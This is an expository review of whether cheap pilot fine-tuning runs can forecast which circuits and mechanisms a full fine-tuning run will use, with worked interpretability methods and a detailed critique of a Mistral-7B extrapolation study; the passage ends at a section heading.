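# Pilot fine-tuning runs as forecasts of mechanisms at full scale

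## What a pilot run is meant to forecast

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune models to turn them into assistants, improve them at a particular task or suppress unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning a large model can be expensive, and one precaution is to do a cheaper pilot run first. The pilot is usually meant to predict a test score, but it might also predict which parts of the large model will perform a task after fine-tuning, and whether the same parts performed it before.

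Forecasts of a model's internal mechanisms have practical uses. Some methods train only the weights that matter for a task, which requires knowing in advance which weights those will be. Forecasts also matter because a model that no longer shows a behaviour after fine-tuning may still contain the mechanism for it, and a little more training can then bring the behaviour back.

The *full run* is the planned fine-tuning of the large model for its whole schedule. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model trains on examples of the desired output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. In direct preference optimization (DPO) the model trains on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. A run can update all the weights, or it can use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices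 added to them. During training, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at a given step. Every run has a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of new weights.

### Circuits, and how researchers find them

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Heads, MLPs and individual weight matrices are *components*. A *circuit* is the subset of components and connections that causally accounts for a model's behaviour on a task, and its *algorithm* is the series of steps the circuit carries out.

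In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, uses for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. "Duplicate token" heads detect the second "John" and record the position of the first. "S-inhibition" heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name into the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including some helper heads.

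The evidence for this account comes from interventions. In a knockout, the researchers replace a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is mentioned twice. Path patching changes only one connection. The model runs on the original sentence, but the chosen connection carries a head's output from a run on a sentence with random names. If this shrinks the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", the connection carried something the task needs. Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards, first to the heads that write the answer and then to the heads that influence those. When they knocked out everything outside the finished circuit, 87% of the original gap remained. This percentage is the circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance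 that it reproduces alone.

When the team in that study knocked out all the name movers together, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took it over. Components can therefore change while the algorithm and the behaviour stay the same. The result also means that a circuit partly reflects the procedure used to find it, so a fair comparison of a pilot with a full run has to use the same procedure for both.

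Patching components one at a time is slow in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, give the estimate for a component $a$ as

$$\Delta E(a) \approx \big(A(x_c) - A(x_r)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a},$$

where $A(x_c)$ is the component's activation on the original input, $A(x_r)$ its activation on an altered one, and $f$ a measure of the output such as the gap between the two names. The forward passes supply the activations and the backward pass supplies every gradient. The price is a straight-line approximation to a network that is not linear.

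### Short pilots and small-model pilots

A *short pilot* uses the same model as the full run, but stops early or trains on a small share of the data. Every component of the pilot has an exact counterpart in the full run, so researchers can compare the two circuits head by head. The pilot is too short to show a *late reorganisation*, a change of circuit that happens after performance on the task has levelled off. Many schedules also lower the learning rate towards the end. A run that stops early never trains at those low rates, whereas a run on a small share of the data can go through a shortened version of the whole schedule.

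A *small-model pilot* is a complete fine-tuning run, including the late part of training, on a smaller model of the same family. A model with 16 layers has no head that corresponds to, say, the fifth head of layer 40 in the larger model, and the larger model may solve the task in a different way. Differences between seeds limit what both kinds of pilot can forecast, since even a second full run with a new seed may end in a somewhat different circuit.

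### Four possible forecasts

The most demanding forecast specifies which components will matter. Researchers usually score it by *circuit overlap*, the share of top-ranked components that two circuits have in common. Some studies instead report Jaccard similarity, the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits, which gives a lower figure for the same result. Two lists of 50 with 10 members in common have an overlap of 20% but a Jaccard similarity of 11%. Either figure should be reported with the value expected by chance. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) compared the top 8 of 336 heads before and after training, and two random sets of that size would share about 0.2 heads on average. They also warn that overlap can be high between unrelated tasks, so they ran a second task through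 the same procedure as a control. When the pilot uses a smaller model, the forecast has to refer to roles or relative depth ("name movers in the last quarter of the layers"), which leaves more room for judgement in scoring.

A forecast of the algorithm is easier in one respect, because many sets of heads can carry out the same steps. An algorithm implies what the model will output when someone alters its intermediate signals, and the score is the share of such tests that match the forecast. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the S-inhibition heads, which pass on both the repeated name and its position. They changed one signal at a time and found that position had the larger effect. If a pilot pointed to a position signal and the full run turned out to rely on the name, the forecast would have failed even if every head was where the pilot predicted.

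A still coarser question is whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace a mechanism. Fine-tuning *reuses* a mechanism when it strengthens or redirects the pretrained circuit, and *replaces* it when other components or another algorithm take over. Researchers can test this by running the pretrained circuit alone inside the fine-tuned model and measuring its faithfulness. Because faithfulness is a matter of degree, the forecaster has to set the threshold between reuse and replacement beforehand. The score should also count correct predictions of reuse and replacement separately.

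Behaviour is the easiest target to forecast because it can be summarised in a few numbers, and the forecast can be scored by its distance from the actual result. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined descriptions of the dataset with measurements from a short standard training run to predict final performance across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its predictor outperformed simple extrapolation from a run stopped early. The predictor doesn't require identifying a circuit, so its success isn't evidence that the short run contained the final mechanism.

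### Two forecasts that need no pilot

A pilot is worth running only if it gives a better forecast than could be made without it. For forecasts of components, the baseline is the *static circuit*, the circuit found in the model before fine-tuning. This baseline is weak in at least one setting, where Chen and colleagues measured an overlap of only 18–24% with the fully fine-tuned model's circuit. A fair comparison would follow the design of *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026), a study of how well final outcomes can be predicted. The study gives the same type of predictor, trained the same way, either facts available before training, signals from early in the run, or both, so any difference in accuracy comes from the information rather than the predictor. The same design would work with a static circuit and a pilot's circuit as the inputs.

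The alternative to using a pilot run to forecast whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace existing mechanisms is to always predict reuse. This rule is based on comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning. The early evidence comes from two studies that appeared within months of each other.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they could specify. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the data, the strings nearly always contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. When pretraining had included very little counting of *b*, the fine-tuned model learned roughly that shortcut, a thin "wrapper" around its old ability.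 Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and damaged its ability to count *b*. They also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. Further training on stories with twists restored the ability within 30 to 300 steps, much faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

The finding of reuse had exceptions. In a model compiled from an explicit program, the attention pattern did change when fine-tuning used a larger learning rate and the data offered no shortcut. The finding therefore held for the small learning rates common in practice, and a pilot with a different learning rate from the full run might reuse a mechanism that the full run would change, or the reverse.

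Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the question in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. The model read which object was in each of seven boxes and then had to name the contents of one box. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did so 82% of the time. The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in the original model and ran exactly the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. The circuit recovered 88% and 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, and 97% of the accuracy of a third model, fine-tuned on conversations. Random circuits of the same size scored almost nothing.

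Fine-tuning did not change the algorithm either. In every model, the circuit finds the position of the right object in the text and then fetches the object from that position. To locate the improvement, the team copied activations from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B while running them on the same input. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B's performance to the fine-tuned models' level, so fine-tuning had made an existing step work better.

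The same study shows why a circuit's components are harder to forecast than its reuse. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the original circuit with many additions. The original 72 heads can make up at most 41% of these. A forecast based on the original circuit would have been right about reuse and the algorithm but missed more than half of the heads. Prakash and colleagues note that their evidence covers a single task and three fine-tuned models.

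Later work has extended the pattern to complete post-training pipelines. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied *caving*, in which a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models they tested, resetting eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The heads already played this role before any fine-tuning, although caving is commonly blamed on the training that turns a model into an assistant. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the finished assistant hardly changed its caving, so those weights do not explain the difference between the two models.

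They then followed the heads through two pipelines with public checkpoints, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, which both apply SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The last stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the DPO and final checkpoints moved each model's susceptibility to hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Reinforcement learning had apparently changed how strongly the model uses a circuit it already had. They claim only that post-training does not build this circuit, since they copied just some of the weights and worked mostly with multiple-choice questions.

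One of their experiments comes close to a short pilot. LoRA training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints made the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B cave to hints as often as the Tulu-3 SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The same eight heads accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers. A pilot of that size would have forecast caving reasonably well but accuracy poorly, because the lightly trained models answered only 48% to 54% of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for the SFT model.

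In the same study, Tulu-3's reinforcement learning stage raised susceptibility at 8 billion parameters and left it unchanged at 70 billion. This difference doesn't show that the small model is a poor guide to the large one, because the released 70-billion-parameter update also changed the weights 45 times less. The comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of update strength.

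Two more results from 2026 support this. Gupta and Gupta used several methods to train models on tasks related to following the prompt when it contradicts a memorised fact. The trained models they examined at 1.5 billion parameters kept 7 or 8 of the starting model's top 8 heads, while the control task, recalling a fact from memory, shared none of those heads. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues taught two-layer transformers to refuse one of two copying tasks and found that refusal used the components that had mattered most after pretraining.

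### Why agreement can mean little

Suppose that 95 of 100 full runs end in reuse and 5 in replacement. A procedure that always predicts reuse, without training anything, is right 95 times. A pilot that catches 4 of the 5 replacements but raises 6 false alarms among the other 95 runs is right 93 times. Raw agreement wrongly ranks the pilot lower, even though it is the only one of the two that can warn of a replacement.

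What a verdict of reuse from a pilot is worth depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pilot shows reuse} \mid \text{full run ends in reuse})}{P(\text{pilot shows reuse} \mid \text{full run ends in replacement})}.$$

A pilot with a ratio of 1 provides no information. If all the full runs in a study end in reuse, they provide data for estimating the ratio's numerator but none for its denominator, however many runs the study includes.

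Short pilots are also biased towards predicting reuse. A few small updates leave the weights close to where they began, so the pilot's circuit will resemble the static circuit whatever the full run later does. With zero steps, the two circuits are identical, so the pilot always predicts reuse.

We also can't infer much about a model's behaviour from a correct finding that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. In Gupta and Gupta's experiments, a reinforcement learning run that barely improved the use of the prompt kept all 8 original heads, while a DPO run that improved it greatly kept 7. Gupta and colleagues found that Meta's assistant and the Tulu-3 assistant differ in susceptibility to hints by about 15 percentage points, even though both are built on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

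A real test of pilots therefore needs full runs in which the mechanism changes. These are most likely to be found on tasks that the pretrained model does badly. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier findings of reuse came largely from tasks the models could already do. They report much larger changes in the connections between components when fine-tuning teaches arithmetic to models that initially do it poorly.

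## A pilot on one per cent of the data

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a short pilot can forecast a circuit. Chen and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to improve methods that train only the weights that matter for a task. They found that attention components shift a good deal during fine-tuning, so a developer who uses the static circuit to choose which weights to train may freeze others that the full run would have used.

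The pilot makes one pass through a random 1% of the examples, at 1% of the normal learning rate. For indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John, it uses 60 of the 6,000 examples. The full run makes three passes through all the examples. If both runs use the same batch size and a constant learning rate, the pilot makes 1/300 as many updates, each about 1/100 the size, so it does roughly 1/30,000 of the full run's training. A normal run stopped a tenth of the way through would be a very different pilot.

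Chen and colleagues deliberately made their pilot tiny because they mainly wanted to know in which direction training first moves the weights, so that they could extrapolate from it. Their study therefore compares three forecasts of the finished circuit: the static circuit, the circuit read directly from the pilot's weights, and the extrapolated circuit.

### From a first direction to a finished circuit

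The method starts from the attribution score, the product of a component's activation difference $X$ and the gradient $Y$. In a model with weights $\theta$ it is

$$E(\theta) = X(\theta)\,Y(\theta).$$

A small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, changes both factors. To first order,

$$X(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx X + \frac{\partial X}{\partial \theta}\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad Y(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx Y + \frac{\partial Y}{\partial \theta}\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

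Multiplying these and dropping the product of the two small changes gives

$$E(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx E(\theta) + S(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad S(\theta) = Y\,\frac{\partial X}{\partial \theta} + X\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial \theta}.$$

A component can therefore gain importance because its activation comes to differ more between the two inputs, or because the output comes to depend more on that activation. By the product rule, $S$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights.

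A full run passes through a series of weights $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_I$. Adding up the changes along the way gives

$$E(\theta_I) \approx E(\theta_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{I-1} S(\theta_k)\cdot\Delta\theta_k.$$

As the steps shrink, the sum becomes the integral of a gradient along a path, and that integral depends only on the path's endpoints. The equation therefore holds whatever path the weights take during the run. But it cannot yet be used for prediction, because its right-hand side contains the weights at every step of a run that has not happened.

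Chen and colleagues simplify the sum with the trapezoidal rule, which replaces $S$ along the path by the average of its first and last values:

$$E(\theta_I) \approx E(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta_0)+S(\theta_I)\big]\cdot(\theta_I-\theta_0).$$

They argue that $S$ usually rises or falls steadily during tuning, so the errors are all in the same direction and hardly change the ranking of components. But steadiness in this sense isn't quite enough to preserve the ranking. Suppose $S$ rises evenly for one component, while for another it stays flat and then jumps near the end. If both components have the same first and last values, the rule treats them alike, although the second has gained much less.

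The final weights $\theta_I$ are still unknown. The last step replaces them with $\theta_0 + K\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is now the change that the pilot made and $K$ is a number that stretches it:

$$E(\theta_I) \approx E(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta_0)+S(\theta_0+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

At this step, the method assumes that training keeps moving in one direction. The paper's appendix supports the step by writing $S$ as an infinite Taylor series and folding the series into an operator that shifts the weights by $K\Delta\theta$. The identity is correct, but it only gives the value of $S$ at the shifted point. The appendix assumes that the full run ends at that point when it takes the updates to lie "along a fixed direction".

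The premise would fail if a run changed direction partway through. The arithmetic tasks in this study are multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter. The first updates might mostly teach it to answer with a letter, and later ones to calculate. Scaling up the first direction would then exaggerate the components for the answer format and miss those for arithmetic. How straight real fine-tuning runs are has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the derivation.

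The second derivatives inside $S$ require too much computation to be practical, so Chen and colleagues replace the product of $\partial Y/\partial\theta$ and $\Delta\theta$ with the gradient $Y$ in the pilot minus the gradient in the original model. They then average the results over ten random values of $K$. This shortcut gave circuits closer to the finished model's than the exact second derivatives did, so the accuracy of the expansion can't be the whole reason the method works.

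Anyone who accepts $\theta_0+K\Delta\theta$ as the final weights could more simply load them into the model and measure attribution there directly, because the sum depends only on its endpoints. Another appendix shows that the trapezoidal formula reduces to such a direct measurement when activation differences change linearly with the weights. The ablations compare the method with training all weights, a random choice, the static circuit and the unstretched pilot, but not with the stretched pilot. That comparison would have shown whether the formula contributes anything beyond the stretching.

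$K$ is also hard to interpret as a distance. Chen and colleagues tried values up to 100, which would take the pilot's 1/30,000 of the training to about 1/300. Steps in a real run partly cancel out, so the finished weights are closer than the total amount of training suggests, but probably still farther than $K = 100$ reaches. Even for the highest-ranked components, the extrapolated part of the score was at least ten times the static part, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how the pilot's small change affects each component. The method's output makes more sense as a ranking than as a prediction of the size of the finished scores.

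### Overlap with the finished circuit

To score the forecasts, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all of Mistral-7B's weights and treated the result as the "ideal" model. They built circuits with edge attribution patching, a method introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that applies the attribution estimate to the connections between components. Each component is a single weight matrix, either the query, key, value or output matrix of an attention head or one of the three matrices of an MLP.

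The comparison covers IOI and three other small tasks. In Induction, the model continues a pattern from earlier in the sentence. In Gender, it chooses the pronoun that fits a name, and in Docstring, it fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The fully tuned model reached 100% accuracy on all four tasks. The figures below are the share of the top 50 components that each forecast had in common with that model's circuit.

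| Task | Static circuit | Pilot read directly | Extrapolated from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Gender | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| IOI | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Docstring | 24% | 22% | 28% |
| Mean | 21% | 21% | 31% |

Without extrapolation, the pilot was on average no better than the static circuit, which requires no training. It found two more of the right components than the static circuit on Gender and one more on IOI, but two fewer on Induction and one fewer on Docstring. Extrapolation raised the average from 10.5 components out of 50 to 15.5. When Chen and colleagues ranked individual weights instead of whole matrices, the means were 22.5% for the static circuit, 19% for the pilot and 32.5% for the extrapolation.

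Whether 21% is a lot depends on how many components the model has. According to Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, the model has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, because groups of four query heads share their keys and values. A layer therefore has 32 query matrices, 32 output matrices, 8 key matrices, 8 value matrices and 3 MLP matrices. That makes 83 per layer and 2,656 in the model. Two random lists of 50 would have on average

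$$\frac{50 \times 50}{2656} \approx 0.94$$

components in common, an overlap of 1.9%. Counting the shared key and value matrices once for every query head raises the total to 4,192 and lowers the chance overlap to 1.2%.

The comparison with chance depends on how components are counted. Chen and colleagues specify matrices within each head and mention components with ranks beyond 2,000, so the larger count must be the right one, and all three forecasts are far above its chance overlap of 1.9%. If there were only one query matrix per layer, and likewise for the other types, there would be 224 components and a chance overlap of 22%. The static circuit and the pilot would then have done no better than random lists.

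A uniform random draw is still a lenient baseline, because circuit-finding methods prefer some types of component whatever the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks in five models. In one of them, MLPs made up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. Mistral-7B has just 96 MLP matrices among its 2,656 components. If each top-50 list contained 20 of them, and the choice within each type were random, the expected overlap would be

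$$\frac{20\times 20}{96} + \frac{30\times 30}{2560} \approx 4.5$$

components, or 9%. With 32 MLP matrices in each list it would be about 22%, as high as the static and pilot circuits scored. Without a breakdown of the lists by type, it is impossible to say how much of the 21% goes beyond a general preference for MLPs.

A better control would be a second task, as in Gupta and Gupta's study. Li and Subramani found that, under one attribution method, the component circuits of different tasks in the same model had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. Chen and colleagues compare each forecast only with the finished circuit for the same task. If the IOI forecast also matched 30% of the finished Gender circuit, it would provide little information specific to IOI.

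Dividing the similarity by its chance level, as some studies do, doesn't remove these difficulties. The static and pilot circuits then score 11 times chance and the extrapolated circuit 16 times, but such multiples depend heavily on the size of the circuits and the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compared circuits from runs with different seeds and found that a Jaccard similarity of 0.53 on IOI was 205 times chance, while 0.76 on Docstring was only 45 times chance.

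The upper end of the scale is uncertain too. The study gives the finished circuit an overlap of 100% with itself, but a second search of the same model would not find exactly the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on resampled data in unchanged models of up to about a billion parameters. The circuits had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.561, equivalent to a 72% overlap between lists of equal size. They compared connections rather than matrices, so 72% isn't the ceiling for Chen and colleagues' study, but it suggests that a perfect forecast would score well below 100%. The two larger models gave less stable circuits than the smallest one, so circuits in Mistral-7B may be unstable too.

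Noise this large is easily enough to explain the differences of one or two components between the static circuit and the pilot. It could also explain the extrapolation's gains of three components on Induction and two on Docstring. The gain of nine on Gender is harder to attribute to noise, and the extrapolated ranking came out ahead on all four tasks at both levels of detail.

The choice of prompts is another source of variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. A pilot and a full run with identical weights could therefore appear to disagree if they were examined with different templates.

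These results don't establish whether fine-tuning replaced the pretrained mechanism. The static and finished circuits overlap by only 21%, but very different circuits can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the pretraining data. The circuits differed by token frequency, yet the connections specific to one frequency band improved performance on the others. In every model but the smallest, the core that most bands shared reproduced at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. The team also built small transformers that used two different rules, and its tests detected the difference.

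Chen and colleagues do report one measure of function, the KL divergence between the output of the finished model's circuit and the output when only a forecast circuit is active. It is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. On average the static circuit scored 1.49, the pilot 1.45 and the extrapolated circuit 1.07. Extrapolation again did best, but there is no random circuit for comparison, so it is unclear how bad a value of 1.5 is. Running the static circuit inside the fully tuned model and measuring its faithfulness, as Prakash and colleagues did with Llama-7B, would have tested for reuse more directly.

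### The pilot as a guide to which weights to tune

The pilot did much better at the task Chen and colleagues intended it for, which was choosing the weights to fine-tune. They trained only the weights each forecast selected and froze the rest. In the neuron-level version, where a "neuron" means a single number in a weight matrix, they trained the top 20% of the weights. Accuracy after fine-tuning was as follows.

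| Weights trained | True-or-false logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.27% | 94.03% | 15.66% |
| Random choice | 88.31% | 95.03% | 43.77% |
| Static circuit | 87.49% | 95.52% | 55.83% |
| Pilot read directly | 92.76% | 96.10% | 87.16% |
| Extrapolated from the pilot | 98.51% | 96.31% | 98.79% |

On arithmetic, the pilot's choice of weights beat the static circuit's by 31 percentage points. In the component-level version, higher-ranked matrices received LoRA updates of higher rank, which means more trainable numbers. There the pilot reached 99.60% on arithmetic and the static circuit 83.52%. Language understanding hardly separates the methods. (The paper's main results also give the extrapolated method's score there as 86.31%, exactly ten points lower, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

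A pilot can be a better guide to tuning than the static circuit without being a better forecast of the finished circuit. One reason may be that the two comparisons use different tasks. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B already did well on IOI, Gender and Docstring, but its accuracy on arithmetic was near zero. When the model can't do a task, there is little for a static circuit to capture, while even a few examples may reveal which weights respond to the training data. Comparing all three forecasts with the finished arithmetic circuit would test this.

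The other reason is that the best weights to train may not be the ones an unrestricted run relies on. Training all the weights gave 15.66% on arithmetic, close to the 14% or so expected from blind guessing among seven options, and several of the wrong options are nonsense strings that a model could reject without calculating. Whatever circuit that run produced could not do the arithmetic. Training only a random subset of weights nearly tripled the score, so unrestricted training evidently went wrong in a way that freezing most of the weights prevented. The pilot's success therefore shows where training works well, which is useful but different from forecasting the full run.

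The advantage also shrank on harder problems. Chen and colleagues varied the arithmetic from two-digit to seven-digit numbers and from one operation to six. Accuracy fell steeply with difficulty when they used the static circuit or the pilot to choose the weights, but held up when they used the extrapolated ranking. They attribute this to harder tasks requiring larger changes to the weights, which leaves the pilot further behind. If that is right, a very short pilot is least useful for the runs most likely to change a mechanism. For easy tasks on a tight budget, they consider either the static circuit or the pilot reasonable.

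They repeated the accuracy comparison with five and six operations on LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, where the extrapolated method still outperformed other ways of locating weights. They report overlap only for Mistral-7B, so there is no comparable evidence that the circuit forecast itself holds in larger models.

### Why smaller pilots scored higher

A shorter pilot can give a better forecast than a longer one. Chen and colleagues compared pilots on IOI that used 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the data, as well as pilots with only two examples or one. They ran ten seeds and 50 values of $K$ for each. The average overlap with the finished circuit rose as the pilot shrank, and was clearly higher with 1% of the data than with 10%. With only one or two examples, the overlap fell and varied widely between runs, presumably because so few sentences give a biased picture of the task. Lowering the learning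 rate or the number of passes through the data also raised the overlap.

These results concern the extrapolated ranking and don't show that a small pilot is better when researchers read its circuit directly. A pilot that uses all the data for the full schedule at the normal learning rate is the full run, so the overlap of a directly read pilot must eventually rise towards the maximum that noise allows. This experiment doesn't show where that rise begins, which is the most useful thing a developer could know about short pilots. Researchers could find out by running pilots at the normal learning rate and stopping them at several points in the schedule.

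The trend is also unexpected if, as the method assumes, training moves steadily in one direction. A larger pilot should then measure that direction more accurately, since the quirks of individual examples would average out, and a smaller $K$ would compensate for the larger first step. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger update, which they say leaves less room for extrapolation and contains more noise unrelated to the gradient. Another possibility is that the range of $K$ did not shrink enough for the larger pilots, so the extrapolation overshot. Or the direction may turn early in the run, so that a larger pilot already averages over part of the turn, which would contradict the formula's assumption of a fixed direction.

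### Which results used the finished model

The extrapolated ranking's average lead of five components is the study's main evidence that a pilot can forecast a circuit, but how Chen and colleagues chose $K$ weakens it. For each task, they tried values from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, measured the overlap with the fully tuned model's circuit, and used the best values to set the range for sampling. A developer who hasn't yet done the full run can't measure that overlap, and choosing a setting by its score tends to inflate that score.

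How much this matters depends on the task. For true-or-false logic and arithmetic, which the model could barely do before fine-tuning, values of $K$ from 10 to 80 worked about equally well, so knowing the answer can have helped only a little. For Docstring, IOI and Gender, the good values lay between 0 and 10, and at $K=0$ the formula returns the static circuit. Three of the four tasks in the overlap comparison therefore needed values in a narrow range, which was identified using the finished model.

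Chen and colleagues noticed that the best $K$ was larger when the model's initial accuracy was worse, which could make $K$ predictable. They also trained a small predictor to estimate $K$ from the original model's internal activations. Using activations from the middle layer, the overlap was 32% on logic, 34% on a sentiment task and 30% on arithmetic, about the same as averaging over ten values. This looks promising, but they trained the predictor on overlaps with fully tuned models, and the description includes no test on tasks left out of its training. A fair test would fit the predictor on some tasks and fix $K$ for the others before anyone fine-tuned on them.

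The fully tuned model is also a questionable "ideal". Chen and colleagues chose it partly because unrestricted training shows how a mechanism develops naturally, and partly because it should guarantee good accuracy. On arithmetic, however, full fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy in both comparisons in their ablation, with 15.66% in the neuron-level one and 71.83% in the component-level one. Yet they used this kind of model as the reference when they set $K$ for arithmetic and measured an overlap of 31.4%. Training guided by the same forecast then reached 100% accuracy. A ranking can evidently resemble the circuit of a poor model about as well as those of good ones. This objection does not apply to the four tasks in the main comparison, which the reference model solved completely. And if the aim is to forecast a particular full run, that run is the right reference even if it turns out badly.

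The paper also reports that the forecast is extremely stable across seeds. Chen and colleagues repeated the component-level method ten times, varying one source of randomness at a time, and correlated the resulting top-50 rankings. When they varied the seed of the main fine-tuning stage, the correlation was 1.00. That result is trivial because the method computes its ranking from the original model, the pilot and the sampled values of $K$, all before the main fine-tuning begins.

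In the other, more informative tests, correlations stayed at 0.83 or above when the pilot used a different 1% of the data, a different seed or new values of $K$, and when everything varied together. The pilot's forecast is therefore repeatable, but repeatability is weak evidence that it is accurate, because the static circuit involves no training randomness and still matched only about a fifth of the finished circuit. Final accuracy also varied very little when the main fine-tuning seed changed, but that result concerns performance, not the circuit. To learn whether the forecast circuit is equally insensitive to the seed, Chen and colleagues would have had to complete several unrestricted runs with different seeds, extract a circuit from each, and compare the forecast with all of them.

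## Circuits tracked through whole supervised fine-tuning runs

How long a pilot needs to run depends on how early in fine-tuning the circuit starts to resemble its final form. Finding that point requires a series of checkpoints from the same run, because comparing one tiny pilot with one finished model, as in the test with 1% of the data, can't show when the resemblance appears. Several teams have now examined such series for supervised fine-tuning.

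Chen and colleagues did the most detailed study of circuits during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and examined the circuit 20 times per epoch. Most of these runs trained the model on two tasks at once. The model had to learn a target task, such as arithmetic, while keeping its original answers on a second task, usually elementary science questions. The loss weighted both tasks equally.

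### Circuit distance and circuit stability

A connection's causal effect, $I$, is the change in the output when researchers patch that connection. *Circuit distance* adds up how much these effects differ between the original model, $\theta_0$, and a later checkpoint, $\theta_t$:

$$CD(\theta_0,\theta_t)=\sum_{i\to j}\big|\,I_{\theta_t}(i\to j)-I_{\theta_0}(i\to j)\,\big|.$$

Chen and colleagues then divide by the range of effects, which allows comparisons between tasks. The distances below are in units of 0.00001.

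*Circuit stability* describes a single checkpoint. The researchers extract two circuits from it, each with a different random fifth of the task's examples, and rank all the connections by their effect:

$$CS(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\big[\rho\big(C_A^{\theta},\,C_B^{\theta}\big)\big].$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two samples and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The idea is that a model without a settled way of doing a task will yield different circuits for different examples. The two measures give four combinations.

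| | High stability | Low stability |
|---|---|---|
| Large distance | The task has a consistent circuit, but in different components | The circuit is reorganising |
| Small distance | The original circuit is intact and settled | The original components remain, but what they compute is still changing |

In practice, these measures don't separate the categories cleanly. Circuit distance also rises when fine-tuning strengthens the original connections without involving new ones. If every effect doubled, the distance would be large even though the circuit was the same. Stability depends on the ranking of all the connections in the model, most of which hardly affect the task, so chance differences among those connections can lower it.

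### Attention moves farther than MLPs

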